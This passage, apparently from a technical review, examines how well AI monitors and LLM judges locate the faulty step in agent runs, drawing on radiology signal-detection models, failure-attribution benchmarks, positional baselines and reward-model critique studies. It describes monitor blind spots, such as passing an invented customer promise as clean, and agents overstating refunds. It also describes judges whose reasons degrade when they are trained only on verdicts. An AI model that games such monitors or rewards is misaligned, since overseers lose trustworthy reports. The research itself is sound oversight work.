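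Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975), in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, described a model that predicts the second kind of performance from the first, and confirmed it by experiment. Let h(a) be the share of faulty cases that a reader flags at false-alarm rate a, and let n be the number of possible locations. The share that the reader both flags and locates correctly is

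$$\ell(a) = h(a) - \frac{n-1}{n}\int_0^a \frac{1-h(u)}{1-u}\,du.$$

The subtracted term is the share of faulty cases in which a sound location outscored the faulty one. For a reader who flags at random, h(a) = a and the formula gives a/n, the value expected by chance. The formula requires scores to be independent and to have the same distribution at every sound location, but they don't have to be normally distributed.

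The operator of an AI monitor could therefore predict citation accuracy from test runs labelled only "faulty" or "clean". If the prediction were far from the accuracy measured in a small hand-checked sample, the operator would know that one of the assumptions had failed.

*Detection of noisy visual targets* (Swensson and Judy, 1981) tested the model on people. Its 80 images imitated noisy CT scans, and half contained a dark disc at one of eight positions on a ring. Six observers first judged images where they knew which position to check. The model used only those answers to predict how well they would do when the disc could be at any of the eight positions. It predicted their ability to detect the disc almost exactly (0.74 on the study's scale, against 0.76 measured), but it predicted that they would locate the disc correctly 57% of the time, and they did so 52% of the time.

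Another experiment varied the number of positions. With two and four positions, the model's predictions were within about two points of the measured accuracies, 90% and 75%. With eight, the model predicted 61%, but five observers averaged 53%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Agent logs often have far more than eight steps, so the model may overestimate accuracy on them.

*Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects* (Swensson, 1996) generalised this approach. According to *Operating characteristics predicted by models for diagnostic tasks involving lesion localization*, Swensson's model predicts the ROC curve, the localisation-ROC curve and the curves for tasks where readers may mark several places. *Estimation receiver operating characteristic curve and ideal observers for combined detection/estimation tasks* (Clarkson, 2007) extended the localisation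 curve from places to any property an observer has to estimate, so an operator could use it for fault types as well as steps. Imaging researchers still use the highest-score rule. For example, *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* uses a simulated reader that takes the maximum score over four candidate sites.

### The shared-evidence assumption

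Swensson's conference paper *Measuring detection and localization performance* explicitly assumes that the yes-or-no response and the first choice of location both depend on the "maximally suspicious" finding in the image. The know-or-guess model uses a cruder version of this assumption, in which any evidence that lets the monitor detect a faulty run also lets it locate the fault. In both models, verdict confidence predicts citation accuracy only because the verdict and the citation draw on the same evidence.

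The assumption fails when a verdict rests on an overall impression. Howe and Webb showed ten people an array of 30 red and green discs, then a second array in which three discs of one colour had switched to the other. People could notice the change from the overall balance of colours. They noticed a change but then picked a wrong disc on 24.5% of trials, whereas a know-or-guess observer with the same false-alarm rate would have done so on 3.2%.

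Howe and Webb then removed the global cue by using rectangles that were half red and half green and swapping the halves, so the overall balance of colors never changed. People noticed a change but picked the wrong rectangle on 11.2 trials, against an expected 7.6, a difference within chance. This experiment therefore gave no clear evidence against the know-or-guess model, which had failed badly when the global cue was present.

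Researchers disagree about whether radiologists do the same with real scans. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) reviews two studies by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists saw mammograms for half a second. They told abnormal mammograms from normal ones well above chance but located the abnormality no better than chance. When women had cancer in one breast, the radiologists even did better than chance on images of the other, healthy breast, which had no abnormality to locate.

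Carrigan and colleagues ran their own test with 12 experienced readers and images that each contained at most one mass. Even for the harder masses, shown for a quarter of a second, the readers clicked inside the mass on 11% of the trials where they detected one, against 4.4% expected by chance. Many of the remaining clicks landed close by, and allowing a margin around the mass raised the rate to 20%, against 9% by chance. Carrigan and colleagues conclude that imprecise clicks, distracting tissue and lucky guesses explain most cases where readers detected a mass but didn't locate it.

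The argument about lucky guesses is the weakest of these. The printed correction counts the masses that a reader saw instead of the guesses, so unless that is a misprint, it overstates how much luck can explain. The near misses don't depend on the correction. The result also covers only distinct masses, while the images of Evans and colleagues included distortions with no clear boundary. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) report in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* that radiologists can sense abnormality in mammograms taken before any visible sign of the cancer. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that both kinds of signal exist, one that guides the eye to a lesion and one that comes from the texture of the whole breast.

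An AI monitor has many overall cues, such as an unusually long log or a large refund. A monitor that relies on one of these cues can only guess at the step, even when its verdict is confident and correct.

An automated detector's design can also prevent it from locating an error. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted one error into each of 300 medical statements and checked whether the unit a detector rated most suspicious overlapped the error. One detector splits a text into subject–relation–object triples and checks each one. Its top triple overlapped the error in 39% of statements, compared with 36% for a triple chosen at random. In about 41% of statements, it could not have located the error because none of the triples it extracted overlapped it. A much simpler method, which checks each clause against the evidence, located the error in 62% of statements, compared with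 42% for a clause chosen at random.

Chen and colleagues, who built the triple detector, stress that it ranked second of five at deciding whether a text contained an error, with an F1 score of 0.609. But calling every text faulty would score 0.667 on a test set where half the texts are faulty, so this result is weak evidence that the detector's verdicts are good. The evidence that it fails to locate errors is clearer.

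The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a model cites good evidence but its verdicts are nearly worthless. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 LLMs on pairs of clinical notes, showing them one note at a time. The two notes in a pair differed only in one sentence, which contained an error in one of the notes. Thirteen of the models classified both notes in a pair correctly less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from coin flips. But on one test set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair, the evidence it quoted from the faulty note overlapped the erroneous sentence 69% of the time. The rate for a random sentence was 12.6%.

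A badly placed threshold can explain part of this. In the highest-score model with d = 2 and n = 10, a monitor that flags every run still cites the right step on 67% of the faulty ones. Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter judge, which flagged all 100 clean runs but usually named the right step on faulty ones, may be an extreme case. But a threshold can't explain all of Zhang and Beheshti's result. Their notes had about eight sentences each. In Swensson and Judy's model, a monitor that picks the right one of eight locations 70% of the time also gets about 70% of its verdicts right at a balanced threshold. Qwen 3-32B, which was best at telling the notes apart, averaged about 60% across the four test sets.

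The quotations from the clean notes suggest a reason. In 38% of the pairs where a model flagged both notes, it quoted the altered sentence from the faulty note and the matching sentence from the clean one. It apparently found the sentence that carries the clinical conclusion, where an error would matter most, but could not tell whether the conclusion was wrong. The highest-score model does not allow for this because it gives every sound step the same distribution of scores.

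Image inspection shows a similar split. In one setting of *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026), three models that take written instructions about which defects count could still locate defects after their overall decisions had collapsed. On a more realistic set of assembled parts, two of the three also lost much of their ability to locate defects.

A monitor's citation can become less reliable as its confidence rises, even when the verdict and citation rely on the same evidence. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) suggests that one early mistake can cause errors in later steps, which makes the original mistake harder to find. Suppose a fault raises the scores of three later steps as much as its own. The original fault then has the highest score at most a quarter of the time, however large the increase. When a fault damages more steps, a high maximum score also becomes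 more likely, which makes the monitor more confident in its verdict.

### What a failed assumption does to a gate

In this example, a calibrated monitor raises 1,000 flags at a confidence of 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.60, so 950 of the confident verdicts and 600 of the uncertain ones are correct. The gate shows the citations for the confident flags and hides the others. The table compares three possible patterns of citation accuracy and gives the AUROC for using verdict confidence to tell right citations from wrong ones.

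| Behaviour of the citations | Right among 1,000 shown | Right among 1,000 hidden | AUROC, all flags | AUROC, correct flags only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know or guess | 860 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Right on 70% of correct flags at either confidence | 665 | 420 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Right on 50% of confident correct flags, 90% of uncertain ones | 475 | 540 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Without a gate, between 51% and 55% of the citations would be correct in every row. If the monitor either identifies the correct citation or guesses, the gate raises that share to 86% and hides few correct ones.

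If citation accuracy on correct flags is 70% at both confidence levels, the gate still raises the accuracy of shown citations from 54% to 67%, entirely because it shows fewer citations for false alarms. Once a reviewer confirms that a flag with a hidden citation is correct, that citation is as reliable as those shown with correct flags, and the gate hides 420 citations that are right.

In the last row, the gate lowers accuracy from 51% to 48%. This could happen if a monitor based its confident verdicts on overall impressions and its hesitant ones on a single odd step.

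In the middle row, false alarms alone raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.62, so an operator should also compute it on only the correct flags.

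## How often the cited step is the right one

The two models above describe how citation accuracy could change with confidence, but the accuracy itself has to be measured, using runs in which the faulty step is already known. Researchers get these runs by adding errors to correct ones or by asking people to label the faulty step in failed ones. The measured accuracy varies widely, partly because people disagree about which step to blame.

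### Faults injected into correct runs

The refund case comes from an experiment in which Mohammadi knew every fault exactly. A script correctly follows the shop's six-step procedure for each request and escalates to a person when no refund is due. To add a fault, a program makes one edit to the run and replays it, so every tool response still comes from the simulated shop. The test set has 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six types of fault. The table shows the results for the main judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to check each step.

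| Fault | The single edit | Labelled step | Detected, of 50 | Right step cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a made-up product code | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Skipped precondition | Refunds without the eligibility check | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Ignored observation | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | 5 | 50 | 50 |
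| Premature stop | Stops before refunding or escalating | 4 | 48 | 8 |
| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The judge detected 257 of the 300 faults, raised no false alarms and cited the right step in 217 of its detections (84.4%). All 40 wrong citations were on premature stops. On the other five fault types, where the label falls on a step that the agent took, the judge cited the right step in all 209 detections.

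In a premature stop, the agent ends the run without making a required refund or escalation. Mohammadi labels the last step the agent took as the faulty one, although that step is a correct eligibility check, and counts any other answer as wrong. In 34 of the 48 detections, the judge gave a step number outside the run. The number may often have referred to the missing action, but the saved verdicts didn't include it. In a later rerun that did save the numbers, the judge detected 44 premature stops, citing the last executed step in 6 and the missing action in 18. Accepting either answer would raise its accuracy on these faults from 14% to 55%.

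Each faulty run has a clean original, the same request handled without the edit. Comparing the two shows whether a judge reacted to the fault or would have flagged the run anyway. Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the faulty versions, using the 251 pairs for which the judges saw both. The step-checking judge scored +0.83. When the same model saw only requests and replies, it detected 61% of the faults but scored just +0.16, because it also flagged many of the originals.

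The step-checking judge's main weakness was in catching invented promises in the reply. It caught one, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs combined. One of the misses was the invented subscription cancellation, which the judge passed as clean at confidence 0.92. In its rationale, the judge goes through all six steps and concludes that the agent followed the procedure correctly. A reviewer would find nothing in the rationale to suggest a problem, and a confidence gate would let it through. By a keyword count, 39 of the 41 rationales for missed promises discuss the reply, and in 11 of them the judge mentions the invented content and accepts it.

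The judge also gave the wrong fault type for 74 of its 257 detections (29%). It labeled 35 of the 50 invented arguments "wrong tool", though it cited the right step in all 35 cases. That label is defensible, since a policy lookup for a made-up product doesn't serve its purpose either.

### Accuracy given detection and joint accuracy

Let F be the number of faulty runs, D the number that the monitor detects, and R the number that it detects and also locates correctly. Accuracy given detection is R/D, joint accuracy is R/F, and they differ by the detection rate:

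$$\frac{R}{F} = \frac{D}{F}\times\frac{R}{D}.$$

A reviewer looking at a true alarm needs R/D, the accuracy given detection. An operator who wants to know what share of faults the monitor will both catch and locate needs R/F, the joint accuracy. Studies have to report both, because a monitor can score 100% on R/D by flagging only a few blatant faults, and it can raise R/F by flagging everything.

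Mohammadi's smaller judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. It still cited the right step in 222 of the 297 runs it flagged correctly. Its joint accuracy is slightly higher than that of the 14-billion-parameter judge, even though its verdicts don't distinguish clean runs from the others.

| Judge | Faults detected, of 300 | Clean runs flagged, of 100 | Right step, given detection | Right step, all faults | Right step, all flags, if 5% of runs are faulty |
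|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 257 | 0 | 84.4% | 72.3% | 84% |
| 14B, majority of three samples | 253 | 1 | 88.5% | 74.7% | 72% |
| 8B | 297 | 100 | 74.7% | 74.0% | 4% |

The last column, calculated from the measured rates, is closest to what a reviewer would experience, but it is also the least certain. The 84% is based on a false-alarm rate of zero for the 14B judge. If the true rate were 3.6%, the top of the 95% interval, only about 47% of the judge's flags would cite the right step.

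A confidence gate would not have made the 8B judge reliable. The judge used only four confidence values, and 89% of its verdicts had a confidence of 0.90.

### What a monitor can score without reading the run

A citation can also be right because the labelled step tends to come at the same point in each run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always cites the last step. Their main data are failed runs from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer. On three sets of these runs, the rule cited the right step 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

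Most of these failures are omissions, in which the agent hands the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task. No step did any damage, so by convention the label marks the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Some runs are also extremely short. In one set, 14 of the 34 failed runs have only one step, so a monitor that cites any step is right on those.

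Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting *positional lift*, the gain over the best rule that looks only at position. An operator can calculate it in four steps:

1. For each run of n steps, score the rules "always first", "always middle" and "always last", along with a random pick, which is right with probability 1/n.
2. Split the runs in two at random, find the fixed rule that does best on one part, and measure its accuracy on the other. Repeat this over many random splits and average the results, so that the rule gets no credit for having been picked on the same data.
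3. Subtract that rule's accuracy from the monitor's accuracy. Add an interval by resampling runs, and test the difference on the same runs.
4. When comparing several monitors or datasets, correct the tests for their number, and give credit only where the lift stays positive.

In symbols, the lift of method f is

$$L(f) = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where A_pos is the accuracy of the best positional rule. The table applies this to τ-bench and to Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with the mistaken step and agent labelled in each. The lifts come from unrounded accuracies.

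| Failed runs | Number | Random step | Best positional rule | Best method in the audit | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B | 110 | 31% | Last, 96% | 12% | −85 |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | 34 | 50% | Last, 88% | 53% | −35 |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | 39 | 14% | Last, 67% | 31% | −36 |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | 11% | Last, 15% | 32% | +17 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | 4% | Last, 12% | 17% | +5 |
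| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | 12% | First, 16% | 30% | +14 |

The 32% accuracy beats the best positional rule, which picks a step without reading the run, but the 53% accuracy does not. None of the positive lifts in the table survived the correction for multiple tests. Across all 30 combinations of method and dataset, six positive lifts survived it, all from LLM judges finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench's mathematical solutions. On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 52% of the time, against 19% for the best positional rule. A negative lift means the accuracy gives no evidence that the monitor can locate faults, but it doesn't prove that the monitor ignores the run.

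The result also depends on which rules are in the comparison. On the algorithm-generated Who&When runs, always citing the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly above the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, 25.4%. Later specialised systems do much better, with one of them, RAFFLES, reaching 51.6% on the same runs. On the hand-crafted runs, the best published result that Naagarajan and Streif checked is 29.3%, against 12.1% for always citing the last step.

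The same check applies to Mohammadi's runs, because each fault type always sits at the same step. Always citing step 3, step 4 or the last step is right on 100 of the 300 faults. A rule that also uses the length of the run is right on 200 (67%), because every faulty run of four or five steps has its labelled fault at step 4, and half of those with six steps have it at step 3. That is uncomfortably close to the judges' joint accuracies of 72% to 75%. But the judges had no labels from which to learn such a rule, and the 14B judge was right on 209 out of 209 faults, of which the rule gets only 150 right.

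Cues other than position can also reveal which step is labelled faulty. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with injected errors. In one of its agent systems, the injection leaves no written reasoning after the faulty step. Judges fine-tuned on that system's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. When Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after the faulty step, which moved the cue, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9. An operator who trains a monitor on labelled citations should therefore test it on runs where such cues point to the wrong step.

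### Detecting failures and locating them in the same runs

Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether a monitor can tell failed runs from successful ones. Their own detector works on the agent's activations. It records the activations h just before each step t and measures how far they lie from the average of successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2 .$$

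Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over steps of successful runs, and d is the number of activation values. The detector uses the highest z in the run as the run's failure score and cites the step where it occurs. This is the highest-score rule from the second model above, applied to a real agent.

On 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded, the scores separated failures from successes as follows:

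| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations, highest z | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.67 |
| Transcript length | 0.64 |
| Distance of the text from that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| LLM judge's probability of failure | 0.43 |

The LLM judge, a 24-billion-parameter model called Mistral Small, did worst. When Naagarajan and Streif asked it for a failure score from 0 to 100, it answered 100 for 640 of the 660 runs. They then used the probability of its verdict token, which varied from run to run but still ranked failures no better than chance. The test was hard because success depends on the final state of a database that the judge couldn't inspect, and a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The result covers one model and one prompt, so it doesn't show that LLM judges in general fail at this.

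Counting steps detects failed runs nearly as well as reading activations on this set, so the study uses length as the baseline for detection. The comparison varies by domain, though. On airline tasks, failed runs are longer, and transcript length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.74. On retail tasks, length falls to 0.46, while the activations stay at 0.79.

On the Llama 70B airline runs, the activation score detected failures well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it cited the labelled step in only 31% of them. The AUROC is based on a comparison with only 11 successful runs.

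Even a detector with a fair AUROC raises many false alarms when failures are rare. In an earlier set of 165 runs, a detector combining activations, text and tool errors caught 63% of the failures at a threshold that flagged 10% of the successful runs. At those rates, a quarter of its flags would be correct if 5% of live runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to decide which runs people review first.

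### Accuracy against human step labels

An injected fault is usually a single edit in one place. *AgentProcessBench* instead tests models on errors that agents made themselves. It has 1,000 runs from web research, tool-calling and customer-service tasks, and experts labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking turned on, gave 81.6% of steps the same label as the experts and matched them on the first error in 65.8% of runs.

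The 81.6% may be close to the most that anyone could score. When a separate group of people relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing any model's suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

The 65.8% also counts a run as correct when neither the model nor the experts found an error. It therefore combines runs where the model located the fault with clean runs that it rightly passed, so it is neither joint accuracy nor accuracy given detection. Step accuracy is not a substitute for this first-error measure. On the tool-calling tasks, the same Gemini model without thinking labelled 77.6% of steps correctly but matched the first-error result in only 40.8% of runs.

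A newer model does considerably better on mathematics. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, needed a judge to find errors in thousands of solutions and first tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench items, half of them faulty. It located 85 of the 100 errors exactly and 94 within one step, and it passed 97 of the 100 clean solutions. The 85% measures how often the judge both detected an error and cited the right step, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 91%. Among the errors it detected, it cited the right step between 85% and 90% of the time, because it must have detected at least the 94 that it placed within one step.

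Theron gave the judge a reference solution and the correct answer for every problem. A monitor of a live agent rarely has either, so it would probably do worse. Mathematical solutions are also short and self-contained, which agent logs often aren't.

Run length matters a lot in Who&When, where algorithm-generated runs average 9 steps and hand-crafted runs average 52. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured how far the cited step was from the labelled one for several methods, all using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the algorithm-generated runs, most citations fell within five steps of the label, which is imprecise when runs average only nine steps. On the hand-crafted runs, many citations were more than 30 steps away, so a reviewer who starts reading at the cited step may never reach the fault.

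Identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) separates step accuracy from *agent accuracy*, which counts a citation as right if the cited step belongs to the agent at fault. In Naagarajan and Streif's audit of the hand-crafted runs, a GPT-4o judge had a step accuracy of 17% and an agent accuracy of 50%. An operator who only needs to send a ticket to the right team could rely more on the judge's choice of agent than on its choice of step.

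### Where a fault begins and where it shows

Suppose an agent reads the policy for the wrong item at step 3, sees no restocking fee, and refunds too much at step 5. Step 3 is the *onset* of the fault, and step 5 is its visible *symptom*. Citing either step is useful to a reviewer, but a benchmark that labels only one of them marks the other wrong.

An example from Who&When is harder to settle. One agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The benchmark labels step 16 as the mistake. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step responsible for a failure, picks the same step by checking whether each step had a correct alternative available and whether taking it would have made the run succeed. Several steps can pass that test. Here, a correct count at step 19 would also have made the run succeed.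 In such cases DeFA compares how directly each step explains the failure, which leaves room for judgement.

Monitors that read a run from start to finish tend to cite a later symptom instead of the original mistake. They accept each step that follows from the earlier ones, so they miss a plausible mistake and cite the first later step that doesn't fit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that no rule relying only on what comes before each step can find every such mismatch. Their method also checks whether each step supports the next one, then rewrites the suspected steps one at a time to test which repair removes the inconsistency.

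The benefit of Wang and colleagues' method grows with the length of the chain. On a synthetic arithmetic task with a Llama 70B judge, it scored 98% at the smallest problem size, against 99% for a start-to-finish checker, and 57% at the largest, against 47%. But looking for error onsets can raise more false alarms. On medical reasoning with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the method located 40% of errors instead of 28%, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 82% to 71%.

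An explicit definition seems to help. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset as the earliest harmful step. In an audit of 140 agent runs, the onset an LLM chose was within one step of the human one in 97 of the 103 runs that both called anomalous. This figure allows an error of one step and leaves out runs where the two disagreed about whether anything was wrong, so it isn't comparable with the exact accuracies above.

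### Failures with no decisive step

In some failures, no step counts as decisive under any definition based on damage. Naagarajan and Streif tested this by replaying τ-bench runs and checking after each step whether the correct actions could still bring the database to its intended state. They counted a step as decisive if the answer changed from yes to no at that step. Of 596 failures, 66 (11%) had such a step. In the others, the task was still achievable when the agent stopped.

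With the same agent, the share was 2% for retail tasks and 36% for airline tasks. It was 87% for telecom tasks, which used a different agent and a later version of the benchmark. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for a random pick. The success of "always last" therefore came from the labelling convention.

The convention also explains many of the LLM judges' apparent errors. When asked for the decisive step, they usually looked for an early root cause, while the label marked the step where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral Small about the convention, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the Llama 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the Llama 70B ones, both still below "always last". So most of the wrong citations on the Llama 8B runs reflected a different idea of which step to blame.

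Different definitions can also give different answers for the same omission. Replay finds no decisive step when an agent gives up on a task it could still complete. DeFA's test can select the step where the agent gave up, because continuing would have been a feasible alternative. Mohammadi's label for a premature stop falls on the last executed step, even though that step was correct. An operator can avoid much of this confusion by stating the convention in the monitor's prompt and allowing the monitor to answer "an action is missing after step 4".

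Many runs contain several errors. In TRAIL, a set of 143 real agent runs with human annotations, 81% have more than one marked error, and the average is four. A GPT-4o judge never cited the single step that Naagarajan and Streif used as the label, though it came within two steps on 18% of runs. Some of the steps it cited may have been other real errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this possibility by accepting several failure-inducing steps per run, and it also grades the reasons given for each.

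### Citation accuracy by confidence

No published study appears to report how the accuracy of a monitor's step citations varies with the confidence of its verdict. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) measures uncertainty about the step itself by replacing the single citation with a set of candidate steps that contains the decisive error with a guaranteed probability. It starts from runs already known to have failed, so there is no verdict whose confidence could vary.

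Other studies score the steps of a model's own reasoning. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) gives each step a reliability score based on how well it matches other sampled solutions that reached the correct answer. Theron asked four open models to state their confidence after each step of solving mathematical problems. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that they were still on track was between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position, confidence separated sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56. Rating work in progress is a different task from reading a finished run, but this result is a reason not to assume that stated confidence drops at the faulty step.

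Mohammadi has released all 2,000 raw verdicts from the experiment's five judges, so anyone could sort the LLM judges' citations by confidence, but this would be only a weak test. All of the 14B judge's wrong citations are on premature stops, so the comparison would mainly show whether the judge was less confident about that one fault type. The 8B judge made 75 wrong citations across several fault types, but its confidence hardly varied.

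## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A monitor's written reasons can be wrong even when its verdict is right. Most measurements of this come from LLM judges that pick the better of two responses. People have recorded their reasons for many such choices, so researchers can compare the judge's reasons with the human ones.

### Why luck helps verdicts more than reasons

On a test set where half the runs are faulty, a monitor that flips a coin gets about half its verdicts right, but it is much less likely to guess the right explanation. If a faulty run has ten steps and the monitor chooses among six fault types, a random guess names the right step and type about once in 60 tries.

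The arithmetic of the know-or-guess model extends to any task with m possible answers. Suppose a model has a sound reason for its answer in a share s of cases and otherwise picks an answer at random. The share of its correct answers with no sound reason behind them is

$$\frac{1-s}{(1-s) + ms}.$$

With s = 0.6, this share is 25% for two possible answers, 6% for ten and 0.07% for a thousand.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in real models. The models rarely reached correct answers through invalid reasoning on mathematical problems, where an answer can be almost any number, but they often chose correctly between two responses while giving a flawed critique. Developers who train models on mathematics guard against lucky answers by dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them so the model must produce the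 answer itself. A monitor's operator can't do that, because the verdict has only two possible values.

### Flawed critiques behind correct preferences

The judges in this study are *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. Developers use such judges to reward other models during training. In one example, the judge compares two answers about what caused the French Revolution. It picks the right one, but writes that both are factually correct and that the winner has a better structure. A human critic preferred the same answer because the other contains historical errors.

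To find such cases in bulk, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro measure how closely each critique matched a human's critique of the same pair. The first two columns of figures below come from their results on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons. The last column is calculated from the first two by assuming that every wrong verdict comes with a flawed critique, which they found to be nearly true.

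| Judge | Correct verdicts | Flawed critiques among correct verdicts | Correct verdicts among flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26.10% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 33.62% | 58% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 44.24% | 45% |

When the critique misses the point, the verdict is about as accurate as a coin flip. A reviewer who finds that a judge's reasons are wrong should therefore doubt the verdict, but not assume it is wrong.

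The percentages probably overstate how often the reasons are false, because a critique that names a real flaw the human left out counts as flawed. Comparing a critique's main arguments with a human's was a fairly accurate way to label it. This method gave the right label for 45 of the 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand. Asking Gemini directly whether the critique was correct gave the right label for 36, and asking GPT-4o-mini gave it for 13.

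### Matching reasons one at a time

A single similarity score can hide several missed points behind one good one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, instead compare reasons one by one. They had GPT-5 split human explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate reasons, keeping those that point to specific evidence and dropping general remarks. The judge lists its five most important reasons before its verdict, and another LLM pairs them with the human ones. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a vague remark can't earn credit for several. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

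$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|},$$

where R_k is the set of human reasons for case k and S_k is the total score of the best pairing, with each match worth between 0 and 1.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, and scores differed widely even among models with similar accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human choice about as often as the larger o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

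In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, and o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the same response. The human annotator had given four reasons. o3 recovered three of them: the losing response broke the limit, it never named the game, and the winning response left out the idea of playing in advance. o3-mini recovered none. It praised the winner's emoji and clear labels, and credited it for claiming in a heading to use fewer than 100 characters, without checking the length of any advertisement. A monitor that did this would treat a refund agent's statement that it had confirmed eligibility as proof.

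A score of 0.4 means that a judge missed 60% of the human reasons, not that 60% of its own reasons are false. A judge limited to five reasons can't recover all of a longer list. People also disagree with each other. For a second test, three annotators labelled each of 350 pairs of creative writing, and the team dropped 143 pairs because the annotators disagreed. The ranking of models seems more reliable than the scores. Using a different LLM to match the reasons barely changed the results, and the model rankings on the two datasets correlated at 0.85.

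### Paying for reasons only when the verdict is right

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts during training can make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, such training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge's reward for correct verdicts grew almost exactly as it did for a judge also trained on its reasons, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed the decline.

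Wang, Liu and colleagues fix this by multiplying two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The rationale reward is *average precision*, which is higher when the reasons that match the human's come earlier in the judge's list. Suppose the human gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them. If the matches come first and third in the list, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If they come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

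This training raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. It also improved the verdicts of a 30-billion-parameter judge more than training on verdicts alone did, with JudgeBench accuracy of 82.0% compared with 75.7%. The gain in rationale consistency transferred poorly to creative writing, where consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, although training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.17. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

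*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a milder rule. A wrong verdict earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one whose critique matches the human's earns a bonus. Since few datasets include human critiques, a second model learns to predict the bonus for pairs without them. A 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.648 accuracy across seven benchmarks with the bonus and 0.616 without it. When wrong verdicts could also earn the bonus, the average was only 0.628.

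The critiques also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers to programming problems by following only a judge's critiques, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct with the bonus-trained judge, compared with 82.3% with a judge trained on verdicts alone.

An operator who fine-tunes a monitor on "faulty" and "clean" labels should therefore measure its explanations again, because the old confidence threshold for showing them may no longer work.

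### Labels that sway the verdict but not the stated reasons

Both reward-model studies compare a judge's reasons with people's, which tests accuracy rather than faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers change something that should not matter and watch both the verdict and the explanation.

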